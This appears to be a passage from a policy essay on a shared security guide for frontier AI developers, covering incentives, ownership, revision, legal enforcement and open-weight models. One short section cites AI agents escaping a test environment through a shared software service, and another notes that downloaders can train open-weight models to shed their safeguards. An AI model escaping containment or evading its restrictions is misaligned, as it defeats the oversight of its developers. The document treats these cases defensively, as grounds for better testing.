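A common guide also makes warnings between developers more useful. If one developer reports that intruders got past control 14 in the guide, the others know which of their own defences to check. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

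Insurers may charge less if a developer can prove that it follows a guide. The UK government reports that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate, which covers basic controls such as software updates, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to seek the certificate, so the controls probably explain only part of the difference. Insurers have few past claims for stolen model weights, so any discount would be largely a guess.

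Following a guide can also protect a company from legal liability. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company sued over a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar rule for model theft would give a developer's lawyers a reason to support the guide.

### Why it might stay out

A developer that joins pays for the equipment and staff, and its research may slow down. In November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Any rival that didn't delay its own work gained that time on Anthropic.

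Some of the benefit of following a guide also goes to other companies. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to follow a guide that would cost them $40 million a year each in security work and delayed research. Each developer that follows it makes a disastrous theft less likely, which is worth $25 million a year to each company because a disaster at either one would scare away customers of both. The table shows each company's yearly gain or loss in millions of dollars.

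| | B follows the guide | B stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the guide** | A +10, B +10 | A −15, B +25 |
| **A stays out** | A +25, B −15 | A 0, B 0 |

If B follows the guide, A gets $25 million by not following it and $10 million by following it. If B doesn't follow the guide, A gets nothing by not following it and loses $15 million by following it. The same payoffs apply to B, so each does better by not following the guide, whatever the other does. Both therefore get nothing, although each would have gained $10 million if both had followed it.

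Outside incentives worth more than $15 million a year to each company that joins would change this. The $9 million saving on audits and a $4 million insurance discount total only $13 million. A government contract open only to companies that follow the guide, and earning each another $5 million, would raise the total to $18 million and make joining the better choice for both. A fine of more than $15 million for staying out would have the same effect.

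Sometimes a common start date is enough to get both companies to join. Suppose customers accept the guide only if both companies use it, and their acceptance is worth $20 million to each. If B has joined, A now gets $30 million by joining and $25 million by staying out. But A still loses $15 million if it joins alone, so neither company wants to go first. If both sign on the same day, neither has a reason to leave.

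A third developer that stays out can undo the deal between the other two. If it takes $20 million a year in business from each of them while the guide slows them down, each developer's $10 million gain becomes a $10 million loss.

Frontier developers' behaviour fits the first case better where controls are expensive. OpenAI's 2025 framework let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims that in the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from their own safety promises or found ways around them, with no external standard to stop them. ARI campaigns for federal rules, so it has a reason to emphasise such cases. In September 2026, OpenAI called on Congress to make independent assessment and testing before release mandatory, according to Stanciuc (2026), in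 *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI may also hope to shape the rules, but a company has good reason to want a law if it fears that rivals won't adopt voluntary controls.

### Who should own the guide

The owner of the technical guide writes the tests, corrects them and decides when a new version takes effect. Four kinds of organisation could own the guide.

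| Possible owner | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Main risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as NIST | Weeks for small changes, years for new editions | Strong on ordinary computer security | High, if it publishes drafts and answers comments | Political orders and lobbying |
| Formal standards body, such as ETSI | Under a year if it starts from a finished text | Depends on which members take part | High in Europe, where national bodies vote | Large companies can send the most engineers |
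| Industry forum, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Potentially the fastest | Direct knowledge of frontier systems | Low among outsiders | The guide would judge its own members |
| Independent task force, such as the SL5 Task Force | About a year to a first version | Drawn from developers, chip makers and security agencies | No public mandate | Dependence on funders and on developers' cooperation |

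Many people in Washington support NIST. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed having NIST write standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. But CAISI is small, with funding of $15 million a year according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The office proposes raising this to $100 million and letting CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. NIST's slow progress on its control overlays for AI suggests that it needs more staff.

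A government owner also has to be willing to publish the guide. The White House discussed a framework for evaluating models' cybersecurity risks with OpenAI and Anthropic but doesn't plan to release the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The columnist partly defends the secrecy because knowledge of what models can do in an attack may be strategically valuable. That is a good reason to keep some attack methods secret, but not to withhold the pass mark for a test of access controls.

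ETSI turned the British AI code into a technical specification in about three months and a European standard in 11 months. It could do this because the British government had already written the text and consulted on it. The assessment specification did not start from such a text and has taken longer. An outside group could therefore save ETSI a lot of time by giving it a finished set of tests.

The Frontier Model Forum knows the systems best. Its reports describe how members approach safety frameworks and collect good practice, but they don't give an outsider grounds to fail a member. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024, but those six did not include xAI or Nvidia, which signed the White House Accord. A guide from the forum alone would also raise the same antitrust concerns as any agreement between competitors.

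The SL5 Task Force brings in more outsiders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts it, the roughly 50 participants work in two tracks. Executives and officials look for obstacles to adoption, while engineers and security researchers work on the technical problems. The task force also plans to build prototypes, which may show that a control is impractical before anyone adopts it. But no developer has to adopt its standard, and the task force can't do its work if developers stop taking part.

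A California government report of November 2026 proposes that the state set mandatory standards and that licensed private verifiers turn them into testing procedures, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. If each verifier wrote its own procedures, a developer could look for the one with the easiest tests. It would be better for one body to be responsible for the tests and for the verifiers only to run them.

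The best arrangement is probably for an independent task force to draft the tests and for NIST or ETSI to adopt them after public comment. This uses engineers' knowledge while leaving the final decision to an organisation that developers don't run. The guide's owner should also have a budget that developers can't withdraw after an unwelcome revision.

### How Britain's device code became law

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines for makers of internet-connected consumer devices. ETSI based a technical specification on it in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its duties took effect on 29 April 2024, five and a half years after the code.

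The law covers only parts of the first three guidelines. Manufacturers may not use the same default password on every device, must publish a way to report security faults, and must state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum update period, so a manufacturer that promises one month of updates and delivers them complies. Guidelines such as those on encrypted communication and software integrity stayed voluntary. Each product needs a statement of compliance. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

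The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, has tracked one of the three duties since 2018, the year of the code. It measures the share of device makers worldwide that give the public a way to report security faults. That share was just under 10% in 2018, about 27% in 2022 and about 36% in 2024, the year the law took effect. From 2018 to 2022 it rose by just over four percentage points a year. At that rate, it would not have reached 90% until about 2037.

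These figures can't separate the effects of the code and the law. Some manufacturers probably acted before 2024 because they knew the law was coming, and others in the sample may not sell in Britain. But the figures show that a cheap, clearly worded measure spread slowly while it was voluntary. An expensive control that slows down research would probably spread even more slowly, although persuading six AI companies is easier than persuading hundreds of device makers.

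CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds a similar pattern in American state AI laws, where the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice passed. If lawmakers took the same approach to ETSI's AI standard, they might start with its requirements to publish hashes of released model files and a vulnerability reporting policy. Both requirements are easy to test but would do little to stop a nation-state from stealing model weights, so lawmakers who begin with the easiest provisions should also set a date for considering the harder ones.

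### Revising the tests and keeping the principles

Suppose a guide is at version 2.3 when AI agents escape from a test environment through a shared software service, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The principle "keep test environments isolated" still applies, so the guide's owner only has to add a test, and the companies don't have to renegotiate the principle.

The guide's owner issues version 2.3.1, which requires an assessor to try to reach the internet through every shared service, and to try again whenever someone rebuilds one. Developers have 14 days to run the test. Because the owner skipped the usual public comment, the change expires after six months unless the owner confirms it following a full review. Without this limit, the owner could use emergency powers to rewrite the guide without consulting anyone.

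A developer that passed version 2.3 keeps that result, but it can't claim to meet 2.3.1 until it passes the new test. Contracts and audit reports should therefore give the full version number. The first number should change only when developers have to do substantial new work.

The transition period should depend on how long the control takes to implement. An administrator can change a login setting in a day, but work on a building may take years. NIST approved the encryption standard FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 and planned to keep validations under the previous standard active until September 2026. Ohio's law gives companies one year to conform after a framework's publisher revises it. A guide could give developers 30 days for settings, a year for new equipment and longer for chips and buildings, with temporary measures in the meantime.

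Lawmakers can accidentally tie manufacturers to an old edition of a guide. Britain's 2023 device regulations refer to the June 2020 edition of EN 303 645, but ETSI published a new edition in September 2024. A manufacturer that follows the new edition still has to check that it meets the old one. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting an official update the reference after a short consultation.

The guide also needs a way to approve equivalent safeguards. A developer might want to replace two-person approval for access to model weights with new hardware that releases the weights only to signed software. The developer would submit the design and results from the same attack tests, and the guide's owner would publish its decision so that other developers could use the method. This would fix a weakness of the EU's code of practice, which allows substitutes but has no test for them.

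If the owner misses its deadline, the request should count as denied for now, because the developer can keep using the original control. By contrast, a House bill on government testing of models would let a developer deploy its model if the government didn't finish its review in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That rule protects a company from an agency that never replies, which matters more when the company can't release a product without an answer.

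### Do technical guides go stale?

New editions of security standards are slow to appear. NIST took 18 years to replace FIPS 140-2 with FIPS 140-3. It published the fourth revision of its control catalogue, SP 800-53, in April 2013 and the fifth in September 2020. ETSI took just over four years to produce the new edition of its device standard. If a frontier AI guide followed any of these schedules, several generations of models would come out between editions.

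Smaller changes can be made much faster. On 22 July 2025, NIST asked for comments on changes to SP 800-53, mostly about software updates, and it published the changes about five weeks later, on 27 August. DISA issued lists of corrections to its product guides in April and July 2025. Both organisations had permanent staff and a numbered text in which they could change one item without changing the others.

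The worry about stale guides is therefore a good argument against putting detailed tests in a law or waiting for complete new editions, but a much weaker one against detailed tests themselves. An owner that publishes corrections every three months and can make emergency changes in two weeks would respond faster than most developers can change their equipment. The larger danger is that nobody funds the work after the first version, so signatories to a common guide should commit to several years of funding when they join.

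### When a public promise becomes a duty

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can already act against some broken promises because federal law prohibits deceptive business practices. FTC policy treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A company doesn't have to promise anything about its security, but any promise it makes must not mislead.

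In 2020, for example, the FTC alleged that the video-call company Zoom had advertised "end-to-end, 256-bit encryption" while providing weaker protection. The claim was specific enough for investigators to compare it with the product. Zoom settled, and the order required a security programme and regular outside assessments but imposed no fine. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, though it can seek penalties if the company violates the order.

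Vague promises are much harder to enforce. Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced embedded assessors from four organisations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objected that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

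The FTC would struggle to prove that promise false because nobody had defined "employee-like". A guide could set a maximum wait for an interview and list the systems an embedded evaluator must be able to read. A developer that publicly claimed to follow the guide and then refused access would be closer to Zoom's position.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act goes further than general consumer law. It took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (Tam, *United States*). It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still choose what to promise, so this law also gives them a reason to promise less. ARI (2026) proposes to address this by holding every published framework to minimum federal standards.

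### The November 2026 proposal

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline from November 2026, would take the choice of safeguards away from developers. The outline, which names no author and is not a bill, proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies jointly define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months.

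The outline's models are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Biosafety levels show how a level can be linked to specific measures. A laboratory at the third of the four levels, for dangerous germs that can spread through the air, needs two sets of self-closing doors and a steady flow of air from clean areas towards contaminated ones, both of which an inspector can check. The CDC manual that describes these measures is advisory, but it gets much of its force from research funders and separate regulations that refer to it.

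For AI, the agencies could link hazard levels to RAND's security levels. For instance, a model that could substantially help a criminal group attack a power grid might need SL3, while one that could automate AI research might need SL5. Assessors would then need two sets of tests, one for what the model can do and one for the safeguards.

Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect the model from theft and misuse. The outline doesn't specify whether an examiner could stop a release. Its penalties are narrower than the rest of the plan. They appear under a heading on defence AI and would apply to companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warnings or misrepresent their systems.

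Six months is a very short time for this work. ETSI took 11 months to adopt a text that already existed, and these agencies would have to agree on both the hazards and the safeguards. They could meet the deadline by starting with existing controls, such as RAND's 262 for SL3, and publishing a first version for only the most dangerous models.

The outline competes with several bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would embed government evaluators in companies and require models to meet government safety standards, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. A rival, the FRONTIER Act, has no binding federal safety standards. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the shape of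 the party's effort on AI is still unclear. Developers therefore can't assume that a law will soon set the tests for them.

### Small developers and open-weight models

A full set of frontier controls could bankrupt a small developer, so most proposals include a size threshold. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train. If the operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered systems are those offered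 to third parties, while the attack on Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Revenue is a poor measure of how much protection a model needs. Thieves want a model for its capabilities, and a company with 40 employees and no sales might train a dangerous model. A guide should base its strictest controls on the model's hazard level and use company size only to decide how much paperwork and outside assessment to require. A small company with an ordinary model could then follow a short list of controls, such as strong logins, timely software updates and an inventory of its models.

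Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, need different controls. A developer needs to protect the weights until it has decided to publish them, because it may find a dangerous ability during testing. Once it has published them, limits on outbound data serve no purpose, but it should publish hashes so that users can check their copies. It can't take a model back or force users to install a corrected version.

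Misuse tests also have to change, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to ignore its restrictions. Before release, an assessor should give a skilled team a fixed budget to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model can do. If the result falls into a high hazard level, there may be no safeguard that makes publication acceptable. A hazard scale would therefore effectively ban open release above some level, which *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* doesn't discuss. A ban may be right for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but the government should state the limit openly and let researchers challenge the test behind it.

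Foreign developers may ignore both the guide and the limit. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, another House bill, would ban Chinese-developed open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. This would reduce what such developers earn by ignoring the guide and the limit, but everyone else could still download their models.
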